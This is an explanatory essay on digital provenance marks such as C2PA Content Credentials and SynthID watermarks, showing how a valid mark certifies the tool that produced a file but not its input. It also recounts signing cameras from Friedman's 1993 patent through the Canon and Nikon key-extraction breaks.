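# Provenance marks that certify the process but not the input

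## What a provenance mark says and what it leaves out

A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign of where a digital file came from. Some cameras attach one to each photograph they take, and several AI companies add one to whatever their models produce. The two main forms are a signed record that travels with the file and a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or words that a matching detector can read. Provenance means the recorded origin and history of a file, and people often confuse it with whether the file shows something true.

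The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose public name for the records is Content Credentials. The coalition was formed in 2021 by combining two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and one by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, lists OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft among the companies that embed these records in AI-generated content. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is one of the most widely used watermarks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

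With both kinds of mark, a tool adds the mark at the end of its work, and the mark identifies the tool rather than the input. The input may have been a genuine photograph, a fake or another company's AI picture, and the output can carry the same mark in each case. So material can come out of a marking tool with a valid mark that misleads people about where the material came from. This is input laundering. It can happen by accident, and nobody has to break any cryptography.

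Suppose a photographer covers a real protest outside a parliament with a camera that signs its files. Three versions of the picture then circulate: (a) the file as it left the camera, (b) a copy that a photo editor lightly retouched with an AI tool, and (c) a copy in which an AI model redrew the whole scene.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. C2PA, in its explainer of the standard, compares a file and its record to two puzzle pieces. Changing either piece alters its shape, and in practice nobody can make another piece that fits.

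A forger can alter the protest photograph and compute a new hash for the altered file. Digital signatures guard against this. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that exact hash and that the holder of the private key made it.

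To establish whose key it is, checking software relies on a certificate, a small file in which an issuer, called a certificate authority, vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or product. The issuer may have a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up a chain. The software has a trust list of the issuers it accepts. Web browsers and signed PDF files use the same type of certificate, as C2PA (2025) notes, but the coalition keeps its own trust list.

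C2PA combines these parts in one signed record called a manifest. It contains assertions, each a single statement about the file, and a claim that ties the assertions to the signer, whose signature covers the whole. Every manifest must include an assertion about actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that holds the file's hash. According to IPTC, the signer is normally the camera or program, and a newspaper that wants its own name on the protest picture adds a separate identity statement with a second certificate.

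*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), lists the steps taken by a validator, the program that checks manifests. It looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signer has a valid certificate on the trust list, and compares the hash in the manifest with a fresh hash of the file. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "Valid" means that the record and the file are intact, though the signer may be missing from the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is on the list as well. The validator does not examine the picture or test it for AI content, and it cannot test whether the assertions are correct, though a reader could easily take either word as a verdict on the picture. Young and colleagues warn that a manifest which passes every check "may still contain arbitrary attestations".

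Some researchers doubt that the system delivers even the narrower guarantee. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the only security claims in C2PA's specifications are that validators can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. They concluded that the specifications achieve neither, in part because validators need not check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. Engineers could repair these serious faults, but input laundering would still work, because it works even when the validator functions correctly.

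### Watermarks and detectors

Many websites strip signed records from uploads, and a screenshot does not include them. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture itself.

Gowal and colleagues describe a watermarking system as a pair of programs. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture so slightly that people do not notice. The detector computes a score for any picture and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. Setting the threshold is a compromise between missed watermarks and false alarms, and in their comparisons the researchers set it so that about one unmarked picture in a thousand would raise a false alarm. A watermark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that might identify the company or model. The SynthID version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. That is enough for an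 identification number and little else, so a watermark often points to a fuller record in a database. Researchers measure damage to the payload by the bit error rate, which is the share of bits the detector reads wrongly; a rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

SynthID's encoder runs after the AI model has finished and does not depend on which model was used. This design matters a good deal for laundering because the encoder can mark any image, including a holiday snapshot. The watermark is associated with AI because Google runs the encoder on the output of its AI products. When one of those products accepts photographs for editing, the watermark can end up on pictures taken with a camera.

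The Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* describes SynthID to researchers who check scientific images as answering the question "Was this image generated by a supported AI model?" Neither yes nor no is a good answer for a protest photograph with one retouched corner.

A missing mark is also hard to interpret. The file may come from an AI model that adds no watermark, an ordinary camera that doesn't sign its files, or a website that stripped the record. The NSA guide advises against automatically trusting media less because it lacks provenance information. IPTC, however, hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. If that happens, people will have a stronger motive to get some valid mark onto a file, whatever it contains.

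### Three questions about one picture

Someone who comes across the protest photograph online might want to know whether a particular tool produced the file, where the tool's input came from, and whether what the picture shows is true.

A sound provenance mark is good evidence that a given tool produced the file. It is evidence about the input only if the tool recorded something about the input, which C2PA allows. It is not evidence that the scene took place as described, because a signing camera can record a staged scene, or a real protest that somebody later captions with the wrong city. A mark identifying an AI model as the tool also doesn't show that the content is false, since a model can draw an accurate diagram.

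The makers of the technology agree on this last point. The C2PA explainer states that a file's recorded history cannot by itself settle whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true", and add that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. But Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have overstated what it delivers.

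The advice to trust the signer works reasonably well when the signer is a newspaper, whose editors can call the photographer and check the place and date. It helps much less when the signer is a camera or an AI editing program. A reader can be sure that the program works as designed and still learn nothing from its signature about the protest in the picture.

### An edit as a function

In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write an AI edit as y = F(x, p), where x is the input picture, p is the written instruction, F is the editor and y is the output picture. The same notation can describe a camera if x is the light that reaches the sensor and p is the settings. When a model generates a picture from words alone, there is no x.

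Suppose that F marks every picture it puts out, and that the mark identifies only F. A reader finds the mark on y and wonders whether x was a genuine photograph or a synthetic picture. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × P(mark | x genuine) / P(mark | x synthetic).

Both probabilities are 1, or very near it if the detector sometimes fails. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the odds stay the same. The reader learns about F from the mark, but nothing about x.

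The reader may still learn something about x by looking at y, since an edited photograph usually resembles the original, but that information comes from the picture and not from the mark. For the mark to help, F would have to treat genuine and synthetic inputs differently, either by refusing some inputs or by writing a statement about x into the signed record. A signature protects such a statement from later changes but doesn't make it correct. If the editor receives an image file with no history, it can safely record only that it received that file.

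Secure hardware has the same problem. A protected chip can stop a thief from copying a camera's private key, but it will still sign any false data that reaches it. Young and colleagues observe that a general system for secure signing "must account for the inputs into the secure enclave", the protected part of the device.

### The protest photograph in three versions

**(a) The camera file.** The manifest on the published photograph correctly records that a device with a certain certificate signed the file, and that nobody has since changed the parts that the hash covers. It may also give the camera model and the time. A hurried reader infers that the protest happened as the caption describes it. The reader is right in this case, but the signature is only part of the reason. The signature does not cover a caption that a website adds later. A location stored in the file may also be unprotected,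 because C2PA lets a camera leave some data outside the hash so that people can delete it for privacy. The signature also does not rule out that the camera photographed a print or a screen. The Office of Research Integrity warns scientific journals that people can photograph an existing image and pass the result off as original work.

**(b) The retouched file.** A photo editor uses an AI tool to erase a litter bin at the edge of the crowd. If the tool writes a full manifest, the record correctly shows that the program opened an existing picture and then changed it with generative AI. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) says a single file can separate a human-made original from a later AI-assisted edit in this way.

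What people can learn from a provenance mark depends on how much of the record they see. In C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the worked example of an AI-enhanced file gives the enhancement the same source label as a picture that a model made from nothing. Only the entry before it, which records that the program opened an existing file, distinguishes the two. A website that displays only the label hides that difference. If only a watermark survives, the detector correctly reports that the AI tool handled the picture, but a hurried reader infers that the protest was invented. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where the edit took place and, when possible, a small copy of the original. A reader could then see that the edit concerned a litter bin. I expect this would help people who open the full record but do little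 for those who see only a badge in a feed.

**(c) The regenerated file.** An AI model redraws the scene from the photograph. Every pixel is new, although the crowd, the building and the banners look much as before. A watermark on this version correctly shows that the picture came out of the model. A hurried reader infers, as with the retouched copy, that there was no protest. A more careful reader can't tell from the watermark which details to distrust, though the model may have changed a face or the words on a banner.

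C2PA's labels fit this case poorly. Its definition of wholly generated media excludes the "direct use of pre-existing media assets as primary inputs", and the photograph here was such an input. The label for AI enhancement could apply, but it also covers edits as small as erasing a litter bin. A tool can list the photograph among its inputs, and a reader who sees that entry will at least know there was an earlier picture to look for.

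The distinction between (b) and (c) matters in practice. In one use case from the C2PA explainer, a human rights organisation checks footage of police violence at a protest for AI-generated content before it goes to court. Such a check should reject the regenerated picture. If it relies on a watermark alone, it will also reject the retouched one, and it will give both the same result as a picture of an invented protest generated from a written prompt.

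### Removal, forgery and laundering

Two other ways of defeating a mark, removal and forgery, are easy to confuse with laundering. Removal makes a mark unreadable while leaving the content usable, and forgery puts a tool's mark on content the tool never produced. Gowal and colleagues describe removal as creating a false negative, where the detector misses a mark that should be there, and forgery as creating a false positive, where it finds one that should not be.

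In input laundering, the tool did produce and mark the file, and the detector reports this correctly, but people draw the wrong conclusion about the input. A more robust watermark makes removal harder, and better key protection makes forgery harder, but neither addresses laundering. A more robust watermark could make the result worse for version (b), because the misleading mark would last longer.

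Published papers do not always define these terms the same way. Young and colleagues separate removal from "misattribution", a category broad enough to include both forgery and laundering. Yang and colleagues use "watermark laundering" to mean the loss of a watermark when an AI editor faithfully reconstructs a picture, which is mark removal under the definitions above.

Laundering can mislead in more than one direction. The retouched protest photograph is real content that looks synthetic. This kind is probably the easiest to produce, since it takes only the normal use of an AI editor and every statement in the record may be true. It can happen unnoticed, because some photo applications apply AI touch-ups automatically. A government that dislikes the photograph could also do it deliberately, by having someone make a trivial AI edit, circulating that copy, and pointing to the mark as proof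 that the protest was faked.

Synthetic content can also be made to look like a camera photograph or a person's work. In an example from Young and colleagues, an attacker strips the marks from an AI picture and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. This is strictly forgery, but laundering achieves the same result without theft, by getting a genuine signing device or program to accept the synthetic picture as input. The resulting marks can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with both a valid record of human authorship and an AI watermark. Both marks passed their checks because neither check takes account of the other.

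Finally, one source's mark can replace another's. Suppose the newspaper had watermarked the protest photograph before the AI model redrew the scene. The newspaper's watermark may no longer be readable, while the AI company's mark verifies. Yang and colleagues call this "provenance substitution", and use the term only when the old mark is lost, the picture is still recognisably the same, and a verified mark from the new provider is present. They note that the copyright does not move with the mark, but the newspaper no longer has a mark to show that the picture was once its own, and anyone who checks the file finds the AI company's mark instead.

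## Signing cameras and ownership watermarks before generative AI, 1993 to 2011

In November 1993 Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, applied for a patent on a digital camera that would sign every picture it took. An investigator could check a film print against its negative, but a digital photograph had no negative, and anyone with a good computer could already alter the file in ways that were hard to detect.

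### Friedman's camera

Friedman (1993), in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, proposed giving each camera its own private key, which the manufacturer would seal inside a protected chip. For every picture, the camera would write an ordinary image file and a separate signature file. The chip would make the signature by encrypting a hash of the image file with the private key. The photographer would have to keep the two files together, because a checker would need both.

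The matching public key could also serve as the camera's serial number, so anyone could read it off the body. Free software would use the key to check the signature against a newly computed hash of the file. A match would mean that the file was, bit for bit, what that camera had produced. Friedman defined authentication in this narrow sense, as grounds for believing that "the image file has not been altered".

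The application already describes much of what later systems use. The manufacturer would publish a list of valid public keys, an early form of trust list, so that pictures a counterfeiter signed with a home-made key would fail the check. Friedman also worried that somebody might circulate a fake checking program that always reported a match, and suggested getting copies from several sources and accepting the majority result.

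Others soon extended the idea. In *Signing pictures*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Wexelblat (1993) sketched a chain from the scene to the camera, the editor, compression, transmission and the viewer. Someone could sign the picture at each step, including compression. C2PA records follow much the same plan. In *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) designed protocols to show that a particular camera took an image at a particular time and place. Their camera had to communicate with a base station before and after each series of pictures.

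In Wexelblat's chain the scene comes first, and it is the only link that cannot sign anything.

### A photograph of a photograph

Someone could doctor a picture, print it and photograph the print with Friedman's camera. The sensor would turn light from the print into numbers, and the chip would sign a hash of the resulting file. The signature would be valid and correct, since the camera took the photograph and nobody changed the file afterwards. The same holds for a picture on a screen. The hash covers only what the sensor delivered, so it can't show whether the camera photographed a real scene or a picture of one.

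Friedman saw the problem and proposed a partial answer. For legal work, the camera would add a coloured border to each image, recording the date and time, light level, colour of the light, aperture, focusing distance and, once the technology allowed, the camera's position. The border was part of the image file, so the signature protected it too. Friedman included the focusing distance and aperture to help expose close-ups of a modified photo.

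This is an early case of input attestation, a verifiable statement about what went into the device. A signature alone does not show whether the camera was pointing at a protest or at a print of one, but a signed focusing distance of half a metre suggests a print, because a photographer across the road from a crowd would not have focused that close. The clue is much weaker for a picture of a cracked watch in an insurance claim, because the camera would have been close to a real watch too. Someone also has to read the distance in the border and consider what it implies, since the checking software only compares hashes.

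Friedman accepted that people could still lie with false perspectives and misleading captions. A later version of his patent, filed in 1995, added techniques against both.

### Two owners for one picture

Watermark researchers in the 1990s were mostly concerned with copyright. A photographer would hide a personal mark in a picture before publishing it and, if somebody stole the picture, reveal the mark to prove ownership. *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) showed that this proof fails in some applications, because two people can each produce a mark from the same picture.

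Li and Chang (2004), in *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, explain the argument with two characters, Alice and Bob. Treat a picture as a long list of numbers. Alice has an original O, adds her secret watermark A, and publishes the result:

Y = O + A

Bob has only Y. He looks for a pattern B that the detector already finds in Y, although nobody put it there. He then subtracts it and calls the result his original:

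O′ = Y − B, and therefore Y = O′ + B

Bob's equation has the same form as Alice's. Each can produce a watermark that the detector finds in the published picture and an "original" that lacks it. If Bob has chosen well, a judge can't settle the dispute by looking for each person's mark in the other's original, because both marks will be there. Alice's mark is in O′ because Bob made O′ from her published picture, and Bob's is in O, a file he has never seen, because O and Y are almost the same picture.

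Bob would do worse if he simply added a watermark on top of Alice's, because his supposed original would contain her mark while her original would not contain his. However, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that even a plain second mark can be strong enough to put ownership in dispute.

The detector works correctly in this case. It measures whether a pattern fits a picture, and both patterns do. A fit does not show when a watermark was added, or even that anyone added it, but people took it as evidence that someone had added the mark before anyone else had the picture.

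Craver and colleagues proposed fixing this by computing the watermark from a hash of the original. Alice can do this easily. Bob would have to compute B from a hash of O′, but he gets O′ by subtracting B, so he would need B before he could compute it. Other researchers still found an attack on this scheme, and Li and Chang describe several years in which people proposed schemes and others found weaknesses in them. Some critics pointed out that even a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand is too high for this purpose, because Bob can keep trying marks until one fits by chance. One proposal was to have a trusted third party issue all valid watermarks.

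Li and Chang showed that a scheme can also work without the third party. Alice picks a short secret key, and a cryptographic random-number generator stretches it into a watermark. For a picture made of n numbers, the key has only √n bits, so at most 2 to the power √n of the 2 to the power n possible patterns are valid watermarks. When n is large enough, a picture will almost never contain one by accident. If Bob could efficiently find a valid watermark in Alice's picture, he could use the same method to tell the generator's output from true randomness, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. The proof models pictures as random numbers from a bell curve, and its guarantee holds only as n grows, so it shows that such a scheme is possible but doesn't show that any actual product is secure.

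Even a perfect scheme of this type would not certify the input, since Alice can also run the program on a photograph from somebody else's website.

### Copying a watermark

In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel (2000) copied a watermark from one picture to another without the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermarking program works. Their method filters the marked picture to estimate the hidden signal, then adapts that estimate to the new picture. They reported that it was very effective on both commercial and non-commercial schemes.

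This kind of mark forgery is possible because many watermarks depend only weakly on the picture that carries them. In Alice's equation, A is a separate quantity that she adds to O, and it may fit another picture just as well. Friedman's signature doesn't have this weakness, because it fits only one exact file. But it therefore fails after any change to the file, even a legitimate one such as resizing for a website, while a watermark should survive such changes.

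In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001) classed the ambiguity and copy attacks together as "protocol attacks", because both target the whole idea of the application and neither needs to damage the mark. They thought watermarks that depend on the picture might resist both. They also noted that copying works mainly on schemes that add a signal to the picture. In schemes that instead hide the message by rounding the picture's values, even a perfect copy of the signal is unlikely to be valid in another picture.

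A stronger mark does not prevent either attack. Researchers at the time usually tested a watermark's robustness by compressing or distorting a marked picture and checking whether the mark was still readable. A scheme could do well on these tests even if its mark also turned up in a picture that the owner had never handled.

### The Canon and Nikon breaks

Signing cameras reached the market. Canon offered image verification on its mid-range and professional models, and the Associated Press used it. In August 2007, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) certified the version for the EOS-1D Mark III.

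Friedman's design used a public-key signature, but Canon's camera attached a keyed code to each picture, according to IPA's *Certification Report* (2007). Making and checking such a code require the same secret key, so the key cannot stay in one camera. Computerworld's *Analyst finds flaws in Canon image verification system* reported that in the second version of Canon's system, every camera of a given model used the same key. Friedman had wanted a separate key for each camera so that one leak would not discredit the others.

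In November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sells forensic and password-recovery software, announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the company used the keys to sign altered pictures, and Canon's verification kit accepted the results. One published fake showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon. Computerworld reported that Dmitry Sklyarov, the ElcomSoft analyst who did the work, had recovered keys from ten models, and that ElcomSoft considered the flaw impossible to fix in existing cameras.

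ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in the publicity, but Canon conceded the main point. Canon's undated customer notice, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, warned that the company's products might wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. IPA revoked the certificate on 1 July 2011, as its product entry, *EOS Original Data Security System* (2007), now records.

IPA's evaluation for the certificate assumed that an attacker tampering with pictures would have "no advanced technical knowledge" and would alter files somewhere between the camera and the viewing software. The system passed all 48 tests that the evaluators ran on that basis. Their list of threats did not include a skilled analyst like Sklyarov taking a camera apart, or anyone putting a false scene in front of the lens.

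ElcomSoft (2011) announced a similar result for Nikon the following April. It had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera and made forged images that Nikon's authentication software accepted. Anyone with the key could sign any picture, including a computer-generated one. ElcomSoft believed the flaw affected all nine current Nikon models with image authentication, and said Nikon had not responded to its warnings. It withheld the full technical details but published the forged images so that owners of Nikon's software could check the result.

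### A stolen key and a false scene

Someone with an extracted key can sign a file that never came from the camera, and once the theft is known, nobody can rely on any signature made with that key. In *The Trustworthy Digital Camera*, a paper on the 1993 design, Friedman had expected such a leak to bring lawsuits against the manufacturer, which would need a lot of insurance.

Someone who photographs a doctored print needs no key and does not have to open the camera. The cryptography stays intact, so there is no leaked key to revoke and no forged signature for an investigator to find. This is much the easier of the two methods, though anyone who looks closely may notice a poor print.

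Sklyarov advised Canon to compute the code in future cameras inside a chip that does not expose the key, and to stop the cameras from running anyone else's software. This was sound advice for preventing key theft, but a camera that followed it would still sign a photograph of a print. Readers of Bruce Schneier's blog noticed this gap in May 2011, in comments on the post *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*. One asked whether putting a high-resolution display in front of the lens would produce a signed fake without any tampering. Another objected that a displayed picture would probably lack the infrared light that camera sensors pick up from a real scene. That may well be true, but checking the signature would not reveal the difference.

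By 2011 designers knew that each device should have its own key, in a chip that never releases it, and that checkers should be able to reject a single camera without rejecting the others. They also knew that an ownership watermark needs some outside evidence or a carefully restricted set of valid marks. They had made far less progress on verifying the input, and as late as 2025 a Nikon camera signed pictures that it had not taken. Friedman's border included some facts about the scene in the signed image, but a person had to notice when the distance was wrong.

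## How C2PA records a file's history and its inputs

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo-verification company, founded C2PA in February 2021. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) said its purpose was to fight disinformation and online content fraud with technical standards for certifying the source and history of media. It released a draft of its standard that September and version 1.0 in December. C2PA (2022) named Twitter, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and the human rights group WITNESS among its newer members. It now has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates.

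Friedman had designed a single camera, while C2PA was also meant to cover what happens to a file after it leaves the camera. Each tool would add its own signed record and keep the earlier ones. These tools start from a file that something else produced, so the standard needs a way to describe that file.

Early versions of the standard let a record name people and organisations as participants. Version 2.0 dropped this in January 2024 and introduced a trust list for hardware and software, according to the version history in C2PA's *Technical Specification* (2026). The signer is therefore now normally a product, whose maker does not know what pictures people load into it.

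### From assertions to a signed file

When a camera saves the protest photograph, its software first writes the assertions. Those for the hash and the actions are compulsory, and others may include a thumbnail, the camera model and the location. The software then builds the claim, which lists every assertion with its hash, and signs the claim with the camera's private key. If someone later changes an assertion, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and replacing that hash invalidates the signature.

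The claim can contain two lists of assertions. Created assertions are the signer's own statements, while gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as another program or a person filling in a form. The signature covers both lists, but the specification attributes only the created assertions to the signer. If a photo editor types "police charge a peaceful crowd" into a description box, that text belongs in the gathered list. A reader who knows only that the record is signed can't tell which list the text is in.

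A GPS position in ordinary photo metadata becomes the signer's statement only when the camera copies it into a created assertion. The hash can protect the metadata from changes without making it the signer's statement.

C2PA calls the hash of the file a hard binding, and a standard manifest has exactly one. When the manifest is inside the file, the hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest contains the hash. The software therefore leaves the manifest's section of the file out of the hash, and a validator checks that this section contains only the manifest and blank padding. A manifest can also include soft bindings, which are fingerprints or watermarks that software can use to find a lost manifest in a database.

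If possible, the camera should also get a time stamp from an independent authority. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the camera's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it.

### Created or opened

The first action in a manifest must be either "created" or "opened". A camera writes "created", and so does an AI model that makes a picture from a written prompt. A program that starts from an existing file writes "opened" and must point to exactly one ingredient, the entry for that file. Validators reject an "opened" action that doesn't lead to such an entry.

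A separate field names the type of source. In its July 2026 white paper on version 2.4 of the standard, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content*, C2PA calls this field the main machine-readable signal for AI content. Its values come from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains, which includes labels for wholly generated media, AI-enhanced media, composites with at least one AI-generated element, and human edits. An AI model that creates a file must record the source type, the time and the name of the tool. When an AI tool changes an existing file, at least one of the later actions or ingredients must have a source type.

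The white paper gives its AI-enhanced file the label for wholly generated media, but uses the enhancement label for a photograph from which an AI tool removed a tree. Two programs that follow the paper could give different labels to the photograph from which the litter bin was erased.

The choice between "created" and "opened" also affects whether a tool must list its input. This matters most for version (c) of the protest photograph, which an AI model redrew completely. If the tool treats the photograph as a file it is changing, it writes "opened" and must list the photograph. If it treats the photograph as guidance for a new picture, it writes "created", and listing the photograph is only recommended. The white paper explains "newly generated" as making something completely new, like choosing "New" from a program's File menu, but that doesn't settle whether a redrawn photograph counts.

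### Parents, components and inputs

C2PA has three relations between a file and earlier material:

- **parentOf** is for the file that a program opened and changed. It goes with the "opened" action.
- **componentOf** is for material that somebody placed into the file, such as a second photograph pasted into a corner. It goes with a "placed" action.
- **inputTo** is for anything fed into a computation that produced or changed the file. No particular action has to accompany it.

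AI tools can use inputTo entries to record prompts, reference pictures, random seeds, settings and even the dataset that trained the model. The white paper calls the full set a "generation recipe" and recommends a separate entry for each input. In the notation y = F(x, p), a parentOf entry identifies x, and inputTo entries can record p along with any reference pictures. If a reference picture has its own manifest, the new record must link to it so a checker can follow the history back.

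This is the closest thing in the standard to a general record of inputs, and it creates a privacy risk. The white paper warns that prompts and other inputs may contain personal information, and it calls for toolmakers to get the prompt author's consent before embedding the text. Pictures can reveal personal information too. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group behind a set of open-source C2PA tools, lists a thumbnail among the properties of an ingredient. If a newspaper used an AI tool to blur protesters' faces before publishing a photo, a thumbnail of the original would help readers see what the newspaper changed, but it might also show the faces.

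C2PA lets a tool that uses a file as an ingredient redact, or remove, assertions from that file's manifest, such as the one that gives the location. The tool must list what it removed, but the list shows only the type of information, not the content. Tools may never redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

C2PA allows ingredient entries to be redacted. The manifest that a redacted entry pointed to must also be removed, unless something else in the record still refers to it. A newspaper can use redaction to protect a source, but readers won't know what the ingredient was, only that an entry is missing.

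Redaction also depends on the toolmaker. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* says that the specifications call for creators to opt in, but that products could override some of the privacy guidance. It adds that, according to C2PA's own study of possible harms, the system could lead to loss of control over personal information and to enforced suppression of speech. A photographer in a country where the police read metadata has good reason to turn C2PA off entirely.

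### The AI model and the altered region

Version 2.4 has an optional AI disclosure assertion, which describes the model. Its only mandatory field is the type of model. Optional fields give the model's name and identifier, the scientific field of the content and the degree of human oversight, for example "prompt_guided". All of these fields describe F and p. A reader can learn from the assertion which model redrew the protest, but not whether the model started from a photograph.

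Marking altered regions is more useful against laundering because it can show which part of a picture came from the AI tool and which came from the input. In the white paper's tree example, the record gives the altered region as a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels, which a website could outline. A region can also be a circle, a polygon, a stretch of time, a page or a passage of text. Another example marks a speaker's face that an AI tool replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video.

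Recording the edited region would work well for the litter bin. The white paper recommends recording regions but lets tools omit them, because some tools don't work within clearly defined areas. An AI editor that regenerates the whole picture to remove one bin has no small rectangle to report. Validators also rely on the signer's statement of which region changed. They don't compare the edited picture with the original, so they can't detect an unreported change outside the rectangle.

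### The same edit with and without a camera record

Suppose the photo editor receives the camera's file with its manifest intact and erases the litter bin. The editing program validates the camera's manifest and copies it into the new file. It then writes its own manifest, which begins with an "opened" action and a parentOf ingredient. The ingredient links to the camera's manifest and signature and includes the program's validation results. The program then adds an "edited" action with the time, the program's name, the source type and the altered rectangle. Finally, it computes a new hash for the finished picture and signs the new claim.

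A validator checks the newest manifest first, then follows the ingredient link to the camera's manifest and checks that too. The reader learns that a camera signed the picture and that a named program later changed part of it with AI.

After a photo is edited, a validator can still check the camera's signature, but it can't compare the camera's hash with the original picture, because the file now contains only the edited version. According to the specification, validators cannot check hard bindings for ingredients. The reader therefore relies on the editing program to have checked the original when it opened it, and to have used that picture for the edit.

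Now suppose a colleague sent the photograph through a messaging app that strips records. The editing program still writes "opened" and a parentOf ingredient, but it has no earlier manifest to link to. The rest of its manifest is the same. When a validator reaches the ingredient, it records the code "ingredient.unknownProvenance", which counts as information, not an error. The file is still Valid, and it is Trusted if the program's certificate comes from a listed issuer.

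Validators are not supposed to record this code for inputTo ingredients under version 2.3 of the specification, but the white paper implies that they do. In both documents, an input without a manifest does not make the file fail validation.

The second record would look much the same if the colleague had sent an AI-generated picture whose own record the app had stripped. In either case, the file would correctly record that the program opened a picture and erased something from it, and the file's parent would have unknown provenance.

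Soft bindings could repair some of these breaks. If the camera's manifest is also in an online database, the editing program could find it through a fingerprint or watermark and restore the link. This works only if somebody stored the manifest and the editing program searches for it. Version 2.2 added fields to the ingredient entry to record that a tool recovered a manifest this way.

### Why a missing history does not fail the file

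There is a good case for this tolerance. Most existing photographs have no manifest, so a stricter rule would stop a newspaper from producing a valid record for any picture from its archive. According to the white paper, raw text prompts and settings often have no manifests either, and some reference material predates the system. C2PA also designed the standard for voluntary adoption, according to its implementation guidance. If unrecorded inputs made a file fail validation, photographers would have to use signing cameras. "Unknown" is also an accurate label when the editing program has no record of an input's history.

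The C2PA specification describes four levels of display for a file's record. The first shows only that a record exists and whether it passed the cryptographic checks, so the edit with a camera record and the edit without one look the same. The second level is a summary, the third gives all the relevant details, and the fourth is for forensic investigators. To guard against laundering, a website would have to show unknown inputs in its summary, which the display levels do not specifically require.

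When an ingredient has no manifest, the signer can give a source type for it. The white paper's example is a program that requests a background picture from an AI tool and receives one without a manifest. The source type is useful there because the program can identify where the picture came from, which it could not do for an unsigned JPEG from a stranger. One passage of the white paper treats the source type as optional, but another requires it for every reference picture without a manifest. The second passage does not explain how the program should determine the source type, and a program that asks the user records only the user's answer.

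Without an earlier signature, the validator has nothing to compare the signer's statement with, so the reader has to rely on that statement alone.

C2PA doesn't allow an ingredient to have both a link to its own manifest and a source type from the signer, and a validator treats the combination as a failure. This stops a tool from placing its own label beside a signed history that might contradict it. However, the white paper allows a tool to shorten a long history and replace the removed part with a source label, which leaves readers with the latest signer's summary instead of the separate signatures.

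The table lists what a signer must record, according to the specification and the white paper. The white paper is guidance, and the specification takes precedence over it.

| Entry | Status | What a reader learns about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the finished file | Mandatory | Nothing |
| "Created" or "opened" as the first action | Mandatory | Whether the signer reports starting from an existing file |
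| Parent ingredient | Mandatory after "opened" | That there was an earlier file |
| Copies of earlier manifests | Recommended | The earlier file's signed history, if it had one |
| Source type on AI work | Mandatory on creation; after an edit, on at least one later action or ingredient | How the signer classifies the content |
| Altered regions | Recommended where the tool can identify them | Which parts the signer reports changing |
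| Prompts, reference pictures and settings | Recommended | What the signer reports feeding into the model |
| Source type for an ingredient without a manifest | Optional in general, mandatory for reference pictures | The signer's own description of it |
| AI disclosure | Optional | Nothing, since it describes the model and its use |

A tool can meet every C2PA requirement for an edit while recording only that an earlier file existed. Most entries that would reveal more are recommended rather than required, and a validator can't determine whether a missing entry means there was nothing to record. Some tools also omit required information, including the fact that AI generated the picture.

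### Who may sign

C2PA tries to make signers' claims more trustworthy by controlling who can get an accepted certificate. It says that only products approved by its conformance programme can get certificates from the issuers on its trust list. A separate list covers the authorities that issue time stamps (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Trust lists*).

A validator must use the C2PA list but can add others. It can also let users keep a private list of signers they know, which might suit a picture desk that regularly works with the same freelancers. The same file can therefore be Trusted in one validator and only Valid in another.

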